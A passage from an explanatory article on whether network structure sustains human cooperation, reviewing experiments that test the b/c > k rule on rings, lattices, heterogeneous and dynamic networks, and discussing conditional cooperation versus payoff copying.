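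According to the paper, stronger selection also generally makes collapse more likely and shortens the time to either outcome. The method can be used to warn that cooperation is likely to collapse, but it does not provide a threshold such as the critical ratio, and it must be trained on many completed runs.

### Testing b/c > k with people

In the models, players follow a fixed strategy until they copy someone else. People can change their minds for many other reasons, so the theory may not describe them. In *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation* (2014), Rand, Nowak and colleagues tested whether cooperation among people lasts when b/c exceeds k. Participants sat on a virtual ring, each linked to the same number of people on either side. In every round they could either pay 10 units per neighbour to give every neighbour b units, or do nothing. Afterwards they saw what each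 neighbour had done and earned.

In the first experiment, 109 Yale students in groups of about eight played 50 rounds with two neighbours each and b/c = 6. Players kept the same positions throughout in some groups, while in others the positions changed at random every round. Cooperation stayed high with no significant trend when positions were fixed, but declined when they were shuffled. In the second half of the game, cooperation was significantly higher in the fixed networks.

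The second experiment recruited 1,163 people online, in groups of about 24, for games of 15 rounds. It used all nine combinations of 2, 4 or 6 neighbours with b/c of 2, 4 or 6, and ran four sessions of each. Rand and colleagues compared the three combinations in which b/c is greater than k with the other six:

| | b/c greater than k | b/c equal to or less than k |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in the second half | Stable | Still falling |
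| Clusters of cooperators | Formed and lasted | Did not form |
| Payoffs | No significant difference | Defectors earned more |

Cooperation in the final round was also significantly higher when b/c was greater than k. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for b/c itself, so the larger benefit alone did not explain it. Cooperation declined in three further sets of groups where b/c was greater than k but positions were shuffled.

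Final cooperation was about the same whether b/c equalled k or was below it, as Chen's exact formula predicts. For 24 players, the critical b/c is 2.2 with two neighbours, 5.5 with four and 11 with six, so a b/c of exactly k is too low in every case. The exact thresholds sort all nine combinations of b/c and k into the same groups as the observed results.

The same rule accounts for several earlier experiments in which fixed networks failed to sustain cooperation. One used b/c = 3 on a lattice with four neighbours, and another used b/c = 2 on random networks with a mean degree of 3.25. In some of these experiments, participants did not see their neighbours' payoffs, so they could not have copied the most successful neighbour.

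### A lattice and an uneven network

The rings in these experiments gave everyone the same number of neighbours. Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012), tested unequal degrees directly. In their experiment, 1,229 students aged 17 and 18 from 42 high schools in Aragón, Spain, all played at the same time over the internet. Of these, 625 played on a 25 × 25 lattice, where everyone had four neighbours, and 604 played on an uneven network, where the number of neighbours ranged from 2 to 16.

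A cooperator facing another cooperator earned 7 points, a defector facing a cooperator earned 10, and anyone facing a defector earned 0. As in the ring experiments, each participant chose one action to play against all neighbours. The students played 51 rounds with fixed neighbours, then 59 rounds with neighbours that changed every round.

With fixed neighbours, cooperation followed nearly the same course on both networks. It began at about 60 percent, dropped quickly to about 40 percent and then declined slowly to about 30 percent. A later analysis of the experiment, *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016), puts the final level at about 35 percent on both networks. In the rounds with changing neighbours, cooperation was low from the start, though the same students had already played 51 rounds.

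These results conflict with the hub simulations, which predict much more cooperation on the uneven network. They also conflict with the weak-selection theory for death-birth updating. For a general prisoner's dilemma, the quantity to compare with k is

(T − S + R − P) / (T − S − R + P),

which is 17/3, or 5.67, for these payoffs. That is above the lattice's degree of 4 and above the uneven network's mean degree of 3.13. With k = 4, Ohtsuki and Nowak's equation gives a stable fraction of 83 percent cooperators. With k = 3.13, it predicts that cooperation takes over completely. The equation is only a rough guide on a lattice, but the observed 30 percent is far below either prediction.

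Rand and colleagues object that the experiment ran each network only once, which makes it hard to draw conclusions about the rule because an unusual group of participants or an unlucky start could affect the whole result. The results from two separate groups of more than 600 people were close, which makes it less likely that the networks gave the same result by accident. This agreement is weaker evidence about whether the level would be equally low in other populations or with other payoffs.

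### Do people copy successful neighbours?

The models assume that players are more likely to copy neighbours who earn more. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues could check this because their participants saw each neighbour's action and payoff per link. Participants' next choices were not predicted by the largest payoff difference they saw between cooperation and defection in their neighbourhood.

A participant's previous move and the number of neighbours who had cooperated did predict whether the participant would cooperate. People who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again if many of their neighbours had cooperated too. Those who had just defected were less likely to cooperate, and responded weakly or even negatively to cooperation around them. The paper calls this pattern moody conditional cooperation. It also identifies some people who almost always cooperated and others who almost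 always defected. An earlier lattice experiment with the same payoffs, *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* (2010), also found a mixture of types, with cooperation declining to a low but nonzero level.

Degrees need not matter much if a person's chance of cooperating depends on the fraction of neighbours who cooperated. As long as cooperation is unrelated to degree, a person with two neighbours and a person with sixteen see the same fraction on average, so the overall level of cooperation develops in much the same way on any network. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) built a model from the behaviour seen in earlier experiments and predicted the same level of cooperation on very different networks as in a well-mixed population. The Aragón experiment confirmed that prediction, although the model did not predict the slow decline in cooperation.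 The researchers suggest that some conditional cooperators gradually gave up and became defectors.

The data on individual degrees also do not support the hub mechanism. Participants with more neighbours did not cooperate significantly more or less than others. This evidence is weak for the largest hubs, because the network had very few of them.

Rand and colleagues' result is harder to explain without some effect of network structure, since cooperation lasted on fixed rings and declined when positions were shuffled. But reciprocity can produce the same threshold, b/c > k, so their agreement with it does not prove that people copied successful neighbours. If cooperating costs c for each of k neighbours and persuades just one neighbour to cooperate who otherwise would not, the player pays kc and gains b. The player then profits exactly when b/c > k, and shuffling would remove this incentive.

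Rand and colleagues argue against an explanation based on repeated play by pointing out that cooperation also declined in earlier experiments where people kept the same neighbours. But b/c was below k in most of those experiments, so this form of reciprocity would have failed there too. An experiment could separate the two explanations by keeping the positions and payoffs fixed and varying only whether participants see what their neighbours earn. Hiding the earnings should weaken cooperation if copying success sustains it, but not if reciprocity does, because reciprocity should only require seeing the neighbours' actions.

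Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011), in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, found that cooperation stayed high when participants could change their links often, but failed when the network changed only rarely. Participants tended to drop defectors and form links with cooperators. A person's degree therefore depended partly on whether they had cooperated, whereas in the death-birth models everyone's degree is fixed before the game begins.
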